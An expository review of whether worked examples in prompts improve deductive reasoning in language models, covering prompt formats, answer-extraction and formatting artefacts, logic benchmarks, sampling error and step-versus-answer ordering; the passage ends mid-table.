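# Do worked examples in the prompt improve deduction in language models not trained on logic?

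## Worked examples, deduction and what it means for a model to be untuned

A worked example is a solved problem, with its steps and result, that a user puts before the question a language model has to answer. Researchers took up the practice in 2022 because it raised scores on arithmetic and puzzle questions without further training. They have also tried to improve deduction this way. It is hard to tell whether the method works on models not trained on deduction, partly because an example can raise a score for several different reasons, and partly because outsiders seldom know what went into a model's training.

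### How a model continues a prompt

A language model takes in a stretch of text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a unit of text, often a short word or a fragment of a longer one; Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, give the number 1854 as an example that splits into 185 and 4. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end. If the prompt is x and the output consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole output is

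p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Many experiments on logic use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output.

This procedure does not change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine the probabilities. An example in the prompt only adds to the text from which the model computes those probabilities. The model's own output becomes part of that text too, so once it has written an intermediate conclusion, every later token depends on that conclusion as well as on the question. This is the basic reason why writing steps might help.

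When the output is complete, researchers run it through an answer extractor, a program that looks for the final answer so they can compare it with the correct one. An extractor that misses a correct answer lowers the score just as bad reasoning does.

### Deduction and the Rex problem

Deduction means deriving a conclusion from premises by fixed rules. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, stress that the validity of a step depends only on its form, not its content. For example, if the Earth orbits the sun, and if orbiting the sun means it has no seasons, then the Earth has no seasons. This step is valid even though the second premise is false. It uses modus ponens, the rule that G follows from F and "F implies G".

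Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, use a version of the rule for categories. If every cat is a carnivore and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore. They built a set of test problems, PrOntoQA, out of chains of that one rule, and the following problem imitates its style:

> Rex is a zorb. Every zorb is a lim. Every lim is a pell. Every lim is blue. No pell is heavy. True or false: Rex is heavy.

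The proof takes three applications of modus ponens, or three hops:

1. Rex is a zorb, and every zorb is a lim, so Rex is a lim.
2. Rex is a lim, and every lim is a pell, so Rex is a pell.
3. Rex is a pell, and no pell is heavy, so Rex is not heavy.

The answer is False. (The last line is still modus ponens, because "no pell is heavy" amounts to "every pell is a thing that is not heavy".)

After the first hop, "every lim is blue" applies to Rex as well as "every lim is a pell", so "Rex is blue" is a valid step, but it is useless because nothing in the problem connects being blue with being heavy. Saparov and He call such a step misleading. It was the most common first departure from the correct proof in the wrong proofs they collected from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback.

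Invented words keep a model from relying on what it has read. It could answer a question about cats and carnivores from its knowledge of animals, without reasoning, but nobody has written anything about zorbs. Guessing still gets the Rex problem right half the time, so researchers distinguish label accuracy, the share of final answers that are right, from proof accuracy, the share of written proofs that reach the conclusion. Saparov and He count a proof as correct if a path of acceptable steps runs from the premises to the conclusion, even if the proof also includes an irrelevant step such as "Rex is blue". Which steps to accept is a matter of judgement. Going straight from "Rex is a zorb" to "Rex is a pell" skips a step, and Saparov and He report scores both with and without such jumps allowed.

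### Four prompts for one problem

The simplest prompt is zero-shot direct. It holds no examples, and the user wants the answer at once:

> Rex is a zorb. Every zorb is a lim. Every lim is a pell. Every lim is blue. No pell is heavy. True or false: Rex is heavy. Reply with one word.

The first output token has to be the answer, so if the model performs all three hops, it must do so within a single prediction.

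Zero-shot chain of thought also holds no examples, but it includes an instruction to reason first. The chain of thought is the intermediate text that the model then writes before its answer:

> Rex is a zorb. Every zorb is a lim. Every lim is a pell. Every lim is blue. No pell is heavy. True or false: Rex is heavy. Let's think step by step.

A few-shot direct prompt puts solved problems in front, with answers and no steps:

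> Ada is a fim. Every fim is a dax. No dax is loud. Every dax is small. True or false: Ada is small. The answer is True.
>
> Rex is a zorb. Every zorb is a lim. Every lim is a pell. Every lim is blue. No pell is heavy. True or false: Rex is heavy.

Few-shot chain of thought adds the steps to the solved problem, and only here does the prompt contain a worked example in the full sense:

> Ada is a fim. Every fim is a dax. No dax is loud. Every dax is small. True or false: Ada is small. Ada is a fim, and every fim is a dax, so Ada is a dax. Every dax is small, so Ada is small. The answer is True.
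>
> Rex is a zorb. Every zorb is a lim. Every lim is a pell. Every lim is blue. No pell is heavy. True or false: Rex is heavy.

Ada's problem takes two hops and its answer is True, so a model that only copied the label or the number of steps would get Rex's problem wrong. Real prompts usually contain more than one example, often eight, and k is the number of examples.

### Where the method came from

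The few-shot version dates from January 2022, when Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added reasoning steps to each of the eight examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt. The accuracy of Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, rose from about 18% to about 57% on GSM8K, a collection of mathematics word problems. Only models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more improved; smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with examples that had no steps. One forerunner, mentioned in the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), was the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, who had models write out intermediate computations, mostly for computer programs. In May 2022 Kojima, Gu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples, put "Let's think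 step by step" after the question, and still obtained large gains.

### What the differences measure

The four accuracies are D0 (zero-shot direct), C0 (zero-shot chain of thought), Dk (few-shot direct) and Ck (few-shot chain of thought). Kojima and colleagues measured all four on GSM8K for text-davinci-002, the InstructGPT model that Saparov and He tested. GSM8K tests mathematics, so the scores do not directly measure deduction, but they show clearly how the four accuracies are related.

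| | No examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | D0 = 10.4% | Dk = 15.6% |
| Steps before the answer | C0 = 40.7% | Ck = 48.7% |

Ck minus C0 measures what worked examples add to a plain instruction, which is 8.0 points here. This is the relevant difference for deciding whether to write examples, because the instruction takes no effort to add. Ck minus Dk measures what the steps add to the examples, 33.1 points, and Dk minus D0 measures what bare examples add, 5.2 points.

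Wei and colleagues compared few-shot prompts with and without steps and reported no zero-shot scores. The one-sentence instruction alone raises accuracy 30.3 points, from D0 to C0. That is most of the 33-point rise that worked steps seem to produce when only Ck and Dk are compared. The remaining gain also depends on k. With two worked examples instead of eight, Ck was 41.3%, barely above C0. Kojima and colleagues ran each few-shot prompt only once, so small gaps like this are weak evidence.

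A value of Ck minus C0 near zero might mean that worked examples don't help, or that the model had no room to improve. In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 98.8% on PrOntoQA with a direct prompt, so examples could have added at most 1.2 points.

D0 is also less distinct in newer models. According to Sprague and colleagues, ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 write out steps by default when given a reasoning problem, so a "direct" prompt may produce a chain of thought anyway. Sprague and colleagues therefore told models to answer immediately and checked how early in the output the answer came. Without such precautions, D0 and C0 can measure nearly the same thing. Zhou and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why an instruction to reason added so little in their own logic tests.

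### Three explanations of a gain

If Ck scores above C0 on a logic test, one explanation is a format effect, in which the example shows the model what the output should look like but doesn't change its reasoning. A model that used to put a correct verdict on Rex in the middle of a paragraph now ends with "The answer is False", and the extractor finds it.

Elicitation is a gain that occurs because the example prompts the model to use an ability it already has. The model answers "True" immediately without the example, but when the prompt includes Ada's solution, it writes out three hops that it could already do.

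Procedure learning means that the model learns a method from the example that it could not carry out before. Such a model would stall at "Rex is blue" under any instruction, and gets past it only when a solved problem in the prompt shows how to choose between steps.

The founding paper, by Wei and colleagues, uses the language of both elicitation and learning. Its title includes "elicits", and its introduction describes models learning from a few examples. Kojima and colleagues favor elicitation, as one would expect, since their prompt contains no method to learn. Zhou and colleagues think that examples supply "procedural scaffolding", which could mean either.

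The four accuracies partly separate these effects. C0 minus D0 is close to pure elicitation. Dk minus D0 is probably mostly format, although bare examples also reveal what sort of question is coming. Any procedure learning is part of Ck minus C0, which also includes format effects and any elicitation the instruction failed to produce. Kojima and colleagues reduced the format part by sending a second prompt, with wording such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to extract a readable answer from the zero-shot output. Few-shot examples make this step unnecessary because each one ends in a fixed phrase. Separating the remaining effects requires experiments that change the examples themselves, for instance by damaging the steps while keeping their layout.

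### The benchmarks

Five sets of test problems account for much of the evidence on deduction.

- PrOntoQA, by Saparov and He, consists of program-generated true-or-false problems, mostly about invented categories, that take one, three or five hops of modus ponens.
- FLD (Formal Logic Deduction), by Morishita and colleagues, consists of program-generated proofs built from the axioms of first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some", with deliberately meaningless facts and the labels proved, disproved and unknown.
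- *FOLIO* (2022), by Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues, has 1,430 conclusions that people wrote for 487 sets of premises, labelled true, false or unknown, with a logic engine to check the labels.
- *Multi-LogiEval* (2024), by Patel, Kulkarni and colleagues, has about 1,600 yes-or-no problems of one to five steps, covering 33 inference rules, some of them for reasoning with exceptions.
- ProverQA, by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, has 1,500 problems of one to nine steps, for which a language model wrote the stories and the theorem prover Prover9 worked out what was true, false or uncertain.

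Random guessing scores about 50% on sets with two labels and about 33% on sets with three, so equal scores on a two-label set and a three-label set don't necessarily mean equal skill.

### From pretrained models to reasoning models

Models differ in how much training they have had beyond learning to predict text. A pretrained or base model, at one end, has learned only to predict the next token. It has not been trained to follow requests, so we would expect examples to matter more to it than instructions. An instruction-tuned model is a pretrained model with further training in following requests. A proof-tuned model has been trained on worked deductions. Zhou and colleagues, for example, took two small instruction-tuned models, from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, and trained them on 9,500 problems from FLD and 3,200 from PrOntoQA, each with a written solution. Reasoning models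 are at the other end. Developers train them, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering.

Training can skip intermediate stages. *SynLogic* (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models, using about 16,000 synthetic logic problems for the 7-billion-parameter model and 33,000 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model could write up to 28,672 tokens per attempt. All tests were zero-shot, with no examples in the prompt.

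Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document each stage of training and its data in *Olmo 3*. They first trained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web text, and then, in a stage they call midtraining, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and reasoning. A shorter stage on long documents followed. From this base model they made an Instruct model, which gives short replies, and a Think model, which writes out long reasoning.

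### Why "untuned" is hard to verify

Here, an untuned model is one not known to have been trained on worked deductions after pretraining. It may be a base model or an instruction-tuned one. Because the definition depends on what is publicly known, a model that counts as untuned may still have had such training.

A model used as an untuned baseline may already have been trained on deduction. Zhou and colleagues used two models as baselines and then tuned them on proofs, and one was the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the supervised training for the instruction-tuned models included 70,000 new queries on logical reasoning, with deduction first in the list of methods. The team also filtered out material with wrong answers or flawed reasoning. This amounts to training on worked deductions. Outsiders know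 about it only because the company chose to report it, so a model may have had such training even if its developer doesn't mention it.

Using base models does not fully solve the problem. Ettinger and colleagues report that about 8.3 billion of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining mix are "thinking traces", long stretches of step-by-step reasoning, many of them generated by other reasoning models. The team included these traces, which cover subjects including mathematics, code, science and puzzles, to prepare the base model for later training. Whether Olmo 3 Base counts as untuned then depends on whether a puzzle trace is a worked deduction, and on where one thinks pretraining stops. Anyone can at least search Olmo 3's data and form a view. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open experiments on reinforcement learning start from open-weight models, whose parameters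 are public but whose pretraining and midtraining data are not.

Using invented words doesn't rule out earlier training on deduction either. It stops a model from recalling facts about Rex, but a model trained on thousands of similar chains will have learned a procedure that works with any nouns. The program that generates PrOntoQA problems is public, and Zhou and colleagues openly trained on its output. Another developer could do the same without disclosing it.

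## How examples raise scores by fixing the output format

Output format affects scores because a program extracts the answer from the model's text. It often looks for a few patterns, such as "the answer is" followed by a word. It then ignores capitalization and punctuation, so "false" and "False." count as the same answer. If it finds no answer, it typically marks the question wrong, even if the reasoning was correct.

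### A gain with no change in reasoning

Suppose a model reasons correctly on 80% of a set of true-or-false logic questions, with or without examples in the prompt. Without examples, it ends its outputs in various ways ("so Rex can't be heavy", "the claim fails"), and the extractor can read only 85% of them. With examples, nearly every output ends in "The answer is False", and the extractor can read 99%. If correct outputs are as readable as incorrect ones, the scores are

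- zero-shot chain of thought (C0): 0.80 × 0.85 = 68.0%
- few-shot chain of thought (Ck): 0.80 × 0.99 = 79.2%

The examples seem to add 11.2 points, but the model reasons exactly as well as before.

The size of this false gain depends on how the program handles unreadable outputs. *ABCD* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, replaces a missing answer with a random choice. On true-or-false questions a random choice is right half the time, so the two scores would be 75.5% and 79.7%, and the gain would shrink to 4.2 points. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves unreadable outputs out of the calculation, which would give 80% for both prompts and no gain.

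Leaving out unreadable outputs gives the right result here only because the invented case assumes that readability is unrelated to correctness. Real models often give unreadable answers because their reasoning has failed. A hand check of 500 outputs in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* found extraction failures in 1.3%. In 47% of these failures the model had given several contradictory answers, and in another 22% it had broken down, for example by repeating a character endlessly. Dropping such outputs overstates the model's accuracy, so none of the three conventions is neutral.

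### One set of outputs, three scores

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much the rule for extracting answers can change a score. Verma ran Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, once on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K and scored the saved outputs with three rules. Taking the last number in each output gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a marker of four hash signs gave 87.87%. Looking for phrases like "answer is" or a closing equals sign gave 54.59%, because this rule often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

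The third rule's mistakes are harder to notice than a blank because the extractor returned an answer other than the model's. A count of unreadable outputs would miss them.

Failure rates also vary by model and by test, so an extractor that works well in one study can work badly in another. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern-matching extractor failed to read 0.1% of the outputs of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 25.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level ones. In *ABCD*, the first extraction pattern worked on more than 95% of outputs for most models, but on only about 70 to 80% for two DeepSeek models.

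A limit on output length can also lower scores. When Verma let Qwen3-8B write at most 256 tokens, 59.2% of its GSM8K outputs hit the limit and accuracy was 51.55%. With 1,024 tokens, accuracy was 93.18%. Worked examples with short solutions may lead a model to write shorter solutions. If so, they would raise the score under a tight limit simply by letting more outputs finish.

### The last number and the box

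*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of this problem, but it bears on logic only by analogy, because it tests mathematics and nearly all its models are instruction-tuned. It tested models from the Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion) families, with Ministral-8B and two older models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B, for comparison. The benchmarks were GSM8K and MATH, a set of 5,000 high-school competition problems. Every prompt, with or without examples, told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a LaTeX box, so the study compares few-shot with zero-shot chain of thought.

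Cheng and colleagues noticed that common evaluation software for GSM8K, including the OpenCompass framework they used themselves, took the last number in the output as the answer. A model with no examples usually put its answer in the box, as the prompt asked, but the last number in the output was not always the one in the box. Suppose a model writes that the boxed answer is 18 and then adds that this covers all 7 days. The software would read 7. Cheng and colleagues changed the program to read the box. The effect on the largest Qwen2.5 models was as follows:

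| GSM8K accuracy | Zero-shot, last number | Zero-shot, boxed number | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, instruction-tuned | 91.58% | 95.83% | 95.75% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, base | 84.69% | 90.27% | 90.52% |

Before the correction, eight examples appeared to raise the instruction-tuned model's score by 4.2 points and the base model's by 5.8 points. After the correction, the differences were −0.1 and +0.2 points, which are effectively zero.

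In their first comparison, across several models and numbers of examples, Cheng and colleagues applied the corrected scoring rule only to the zero-shot outputs and kept the last-number rule for the few-shot outputs. If the old rule also misread some few-shot outputs, that comparison slightly understates how much the examples helped. In later experiments they used the corrected rule throughout, and the result was much the same.

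The results on MATH are less clear. The instruction-tuned 72-billion-parameter model scored 81.64% without examples and 81.30% with eight, but the base model rose from 70.60% to 75.82%. Cheng and colleagues give no corrected zero-shot score for MATH, so this 5.2-point gain could come from format, reasoning or both. They do say that base models often repeated themselves or ignored the instruction, which would favor format as the explanation. Still, the gain is hard to reconcile with their statement that strong models, base or instruction-tuned, no longer need examples.

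### Blanking out the examples

If examples help by showing the format, they should still help with most of their content removed. Cheng and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with the eight examples from the original chain-of-thought paper, keeping the old last-number scoring so that any benefit from format would show. They first replaced each example's question with "xxx". Then they replaced both the question and the worked answer, leaving only a closing phrase that starts "So the answer is". Finally, they replaced the closing phrase too.

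Accuracy fell at each stage of removal. With only the closing phrase left, accuracy was still above the zero-shot level, and it dropped back to that level when the phrase was removed. A sentence with no reasoning in it can evidently improve a score. The middle stages are harder to interpret because blanking the worked answer removes both the steps and part of the layout, so the drop could come from losing either.

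Cheng and colleagues then used the corrected scoring to test whether examples helped beyond fixing the format. They chose eight examples by seven methods, such as picking the most similar problems, the most complex, or random ones. In most cases, few-shot accuracy was about equal to zero-shot accuracy or below it. They also varied the number of examples, and the rare improvements on GSM8K were around 0.2 points.

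To test whether the examples were too easy for strong models, Cheng and colleagues had two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, write the solutions, and gave these to Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. The new examples generally beat the ordinary set of eight, but the zero-shot prompt was still as good or better in all but a few cases. One exception was the largest model on MATH with six examples from Qwen2.5-Max.

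They also damaged the examples by replacing half the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. Accuracy barely changed in most settings. Unlike experiments that keep the examples readable but make their steps invalid, this supports the narrower conclusion that these models did not depend on the content of the examples to solve GSM8K and MATH problems.

Cheng and colleagues go further and argue that the models largely ignore the examples. They support this with plots showing low attention weights for the examples. Attention weights are the numbers that set how much each earlier token feeds into the computation of the next one. But in their own tests, adding eight examples changed which GSM8K questions Llama-3.1-8B got wrong, while its accuracy stayed almost the same. It missed 91 questions under both prompts, 92 only without examples and 91 only with them. The outcome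 therefore changed on 183 questions, and the changes almost cancelled out. This suggests that the model did not ignore the examples, though a trivial change to the prompt might also change this many answers.

### Models that still gained

After Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, examples still improved the results of three weaker models, the recent but very small Llama-3.2-1B and the older Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, also small but more capable, did best without examples. Since the scoring now used the boxed answer, Cheng and colleagues attribute the remaining gains to reasoning, because the examples supplied intermediate steps that the weaker models had trouble producing. They suggest that newer models were trained on so many worked solutions that a few more in the prompt add nothing.

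That is plausible, but it leaves open whether the examples taught the weaker models a method or merely got them to use one they had. Cheng and colleagues' summary is also somewhat circular, because they call a model strong if it does better with zero-shot than with few-shot chain of thought, which means strong models can't benefit from examples by definition.

The study's only results close to deduction are in an appendix. On LogiQA, a set of multiple-choice questions on logical reasoning, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 62.96% without examples and 12.66% with three. On the analytical reasoning part of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, its score fell from 31.84% to 15.62%. LogiQA has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The much lower score with examples probably means that the model was failing to produce a usable answer, and Cheng and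 colleagues do mention repetitive and illogical outputs. Sprague and colleagues also tested LSAT questions with three examples, but they adjusted their answer extractors to each model and dataset. They found that few-shot and zero-shot chain of thought performed similarly overall. The appendix scores are better evidence of how fragile a few-shot prompt can be than of whether examples help with logic.

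### JSON and tags on logic puzzles

A demanding format can affect the reasoning itself, as well as whether the extractor finds the answer. Many programs that use language models require JSON, a format in which software exchanges data as labelled fields. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free text with JSON, XML tags, Markdown and LaTeX on ten models. One of its tests was ZebraLogic, 500 deduction puzzles in which the solver works out from clues which attributes belong to which entity. These puzzles have longer chains of constraints than the Rex problem.

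On ZebraLogic, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 64.8% in free text and 6.6 points lower when the prompt asked for JSON. Qwen3-8B lost 8.3 points with JSON and 16.8 with LaTeX. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano lost 11.3 points with JSON, but its successor GPT-5.4-nano gained 13.5, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.5. Unreadable answers can't account for much of the loss, because Lee and colleagues' extractor searched the plain text when it could not parse the requested format. Across the reasoning tests combined, they found that forcing valid output raised the share of well-formed responses from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell slightly.

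Lee and colleagues also found that examples of the requested format mostly did not remove the penalty. Letting the model reason freely first, either in a hidden scratchpad or in a separate response that it then reformatted, worked much better. They conclude that requesting a format causes most of the harm and that the software that blocks invalid tokens adds little. Verma disagrees in the chapter "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". Lee and colleagues' own results give that view some support, since GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on MATH when software enforced XML.

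Some of the gains came from formats that elicited reasoning. Olmo 3.1 with 32 billion parameters did better on ZebraLogic under most structured formats than in free text. Lee and colleagues traced this to the free-text outputs, 16% of which were guesses with no reasoning. The structured formats contained a field for reasoning, which the model had to fill in. A worked example that shows steps followed by an answer could work in the same way, so format effects and elicitation can't always be clearly separated.

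Mathematics provides a more extreme case. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini lost 26 points on hard MATH problems when the prompt contained heavy JSON instructions. When the model had to reply through a function call, a structured message meant for another program, its accuracy was 10%. It wrote only the arguments of the call, with no visible reasoning.

When a task requires a specific format, examples can help a great deal. In *LLMSR@XLLM25* (2025), an entry to a competition on structural reasoning, Llama-3 had to produce JSON objects containing statements, evidence and a true-or-false verdict. At first the official scorer could not read 16% of its outputs. The team then put each example's answer inside a marked JSON block and told the model to output only valid JSON, and the unreadable share fell to 2%. Because they changed the examples and the instruction together, we can't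 tell how much the examples contributed.

### Chat turns and single blocks

A chat model takes in a conversation as a series of turns, with special tokens that mark who is speaking. Researchers can put worked examples into one long user message, or present them as earlier turns, as though the model had already answered those questions. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compares the two on ARC-Easy, another set of school science questions, with two solved examples and four wordings of the prompt. Averaged over the wordings, accuracy came to:

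| Model | No examples | Examples in one block | Examples as chat turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 67% | 89% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68% | 54% | 73% |
| Falcon3-3B | 86% | 88% | 88% |

For three of the four models, examples appeared to hurt when they were given in a single block, and to help or do nothing when they were given as chat turns. With one of the four wordings, Llama-3.2-3B scored 36.6% with the block and 89.5% with chat turns. A similar mismatch could be behind the LogiQA collapse, though the four models were tested on science questions, and small models may be especially sensitive to layout. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a smaller effect in the same direction for somewhat larger Qwen models, which were about 6 to 8% more accurate at calling software tools when the history came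 as proper chat turns than when it came as one block. That history was a conversation, not a set of worked examples.

### Number, order and labels

Adding more examples doesn't reliably improve a model's output. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) gave five models zero to eight examples and had them sort 200 news articles into four topics, a classification task rather than a reasoning one. They scored the models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a topic's articles the model finds with the share of its guesses that are right. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.53 with no examples to 0.86 with one, then fell to 0.55 with eight. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest with no examples, at 0.91, and lowest with two, at 0.64.

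Dwivedi and Soni's first extractor had scored Llama 3.3 70B much lower still, because the model tended to put its label inside an explanation, which the extractor could not handle. They report the corrected scores, but they also capped outputs at 20 tokens, so a model that began with an explanation could be cut off before naming the topic. Some of the remaining dip may therefore be a format effect.

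The order of examples can matter as much as the number. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. Reordering examples can't change the facts a model learned in training about history or chemistry, so the 34-point difference probably has a lot to do with how the model produced its answers. Most studies of deduction use one set of examples in one order.

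Many logic tests have a third label for conclusions that the premises neither prove nor refute. *FOLIO* calls it "Unknown", while ContextHub, another logic set that Sprague and colleagues used, calls it "Neither". A model that reasons correctly and concludes "this cannot be determined" will lose the point unless the extractor accepts that phrase. One worked example with the label "Unknown" fixes this. It also shows that "true" and "false" are not the only allowed answers, which helps if the model would otherwise pick one of the two. Nobody appears to have published a test that changes only the wording of these labels on a deduction benchmark, so any estimate of the effect's size is a guess. A zero-shot prompt that lists the allowed labels should provide most of the same benefit.

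### Sampling error

Even with a perfect extractor, a score on a small test is uncertain. If a model would be right on a share p of all questions of a certain kind, and researchers test it on n of them, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

Researchers often test models on a set of 203 questions from *FOLIO*. At 75% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 203), or about 3.0 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 81%. If researchers treat two prompts' scores as coming from separate sets of 203 questions, the 95% interval for the difference is about 8 points either way. Most of the differences that Cheng and colleagues measured between few-shot and zero-shot chain of thought on GSM8K would be too small to detect on a test of this size.

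Using the same questions for both prompts and comparing the results in pairs recovers some of that precision. Questions the model gets right under both prompts, or wrong under both, don't help show which prompt is better, and pairing removes them from the comparison. Suppose a model gets 152 of the 203 questions right without examples and 164 with them, a gain of 5.9 points. If we treat these as two separate samples, the scores are compatible with no difference. Now suppose the pairs show that, with examples, the model gets 20 questions right that it had missed and misses 8 that it had gotten right. If examples made no difference, a changed question would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 8 would occur only about 3.6% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which Lee and colleagues used for their format comparisons.

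Pairing results by question reduces uncertainty more when the model misses many of the same questions under both prompts. Llama-3.1-8B missed 91 GSM8K questions under both prompts and 183 under only one. Its two scores differ by 0.1 points, with an uncertainty of about 2.6 points either way if they are treated as separate samples and about 2.0 if they are paired.

None of this protects against a faulty extractor. Sampling error shrinks as a test gets longer, but an extraction fault shifts the score in the same direction on every run. The false gain of 4.2 points for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B was more than twice its margin of error on 1,319 questions, so it would have passed a significance test.

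### Checks for a sound comparison

Researchers should score both prompts with the same extraction rule, and that rule has to suit both kinds of output. OpenCompass used one rule for everything, and the rule still favored the prompts with examples. The best way to check for this is to read a sample of outputs from each prompt by hand. *LogicSkills* (2026) shows that this is practical for formal logic. Its extractor was a language model, and the researchers had GPT-4o check 100 extracted answers against the original outputs. A person then reviewed the five answers GPT-4o had flagged and ten others, and found one clear error and one doubtful case.

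They should also report the share of unreadable outputs for each prompt, along with the share that hit the length limit. If 15% of outputs are unreadable without examples and 1% with them, an 11-point gain might come entirely from better formatting. Even a share of zero doesn't rule out extraction mistakes, because a rule that takes the last number, or the last "true" or "false", almost always returns something. Only the hand-read sample will catch those mistakes.

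Finally, both prompts should request the same output format in words. If the examples end in "The answer is Unknown", the zero-shot prompt should ask for that sentence and list the labels. Cheng and colleagues similarly put the boxed-answer instruction in every prompt. Otherwise, a study might compare a zero-shot prompt that requires JSON with examples written in plain sentences. On Qwen3-8B, the drop in performance from requiring JSON could by itself make the examples look 8 points better on logic puzzles.

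## Whether the answer comes before or after the steps

A model usually copies the order of the worked examples in its prompt as well as their format, writing its steps before or after its answer as the examples do. In a model that writes from left to right, the written steps can influence the answer only if they come first.

### The same proof in two orders

Let x be the question, z the steps and y the answer. When the steps come first, the probability of the whole output is

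p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The steps are already part of the text when the model reaches the answer, so the answer depends on them. When the answer comes first, the probability is

p(y | x) × p(z | x, y)

Here the answer depends on the question alone, and the steps depend on the answer.

For an ideal reasoner the order would make no difference, because the two products both equal the joint probability p(y, z | x). But a language model has to estimate each factor with a fixed amount of computation per token. Answering first therefore leaves it in the same position as with a zero-shot direct prompt, while writing the steps first spreads the work over dozens of tokens.

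On the Rex problem, a steps-first output looks like this:

> Rex is a zorb, and every zorb is a lim, so Rex is a lim. Every lim is a pell, so Rex is a pell. No pell is heavy, so Rex is not heavy. The answer is False.

An answer-first output contains the same proof:

> The answer is False, because Rex is a zorb, every zorb is a lim, every lim is a pell, and no pell is heavy.

In the second output, the model must give True or False before it writes that Rex is a lim. If it gives True, the later steps can't change that answer. It might then write the correct proof, which contradicts the answer, or an incorrect proof that supports it, for instance by claiming that every pell is heavy.

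Suppose a proof takes three hops, and a model gets each hop right 95% of the time when it writes the hop down but can do all three silently on only 30% of problems. When it fails, it guesses, with a 50% chance of being right. If it writes the steps first, it completes the proof on 0.95³ = 85.7% of problems and scores 92.9% with correct guesses included. If it answers first, it scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 65%. A model that could always do all three hops silently would score at least as well by answering first.

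Answer-first examples still contain steps, which the model reads before it answers. The model writes its own steps after its answer, so they can't affect that answer. Any gain over examples with no steps must therefore come from reading the worked steps.

### The tests of 2022

Wei and colleagues ran this comparison to check whether worked steps help only by helping the model access relevant knowledge. If so, the steps should help even when they come after the answer. They set the order only through the examples in the prompt and tested LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters that had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The two tasks closest to deduction were tracking whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone, and joining the last letters of two names.

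| LaMDA accuracy | No steps | Steps, then answer | Answer, then steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.5% | 14.3% | 6.1% |
| Coin flip | 49.0% | 99.6% | 50.2% |
| Last letters | 5.8% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

When the answer came before the steps, the benefit disappeared on all three. Wei and colleagues also had the model write a row of dots before its answer, to see whether extra tokens alone would help. The model then scored 6.4% on GSM8K, about the same as with no steps.

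A few months later, Ye and Durrett's *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) reported a more mixed result. Their task closest to deduction was a set of invented two-hop questions. Among several irrelevant facts, the prompt might state that Danielle is a student and that Mary hangs out with Danielle, then ask who hangs out with a student. They gave each model 16 examples and 250 test questions, repeating this with three to five different sets of examples.

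| Accuracy on two-hop questions | No explanation | Explanation, then answer | Answer, then explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (175 billion parameters) | 40.5% | 29.6% | 40.2% |
| GPT-3 | 49.5% | 47.1% | 51.3% |
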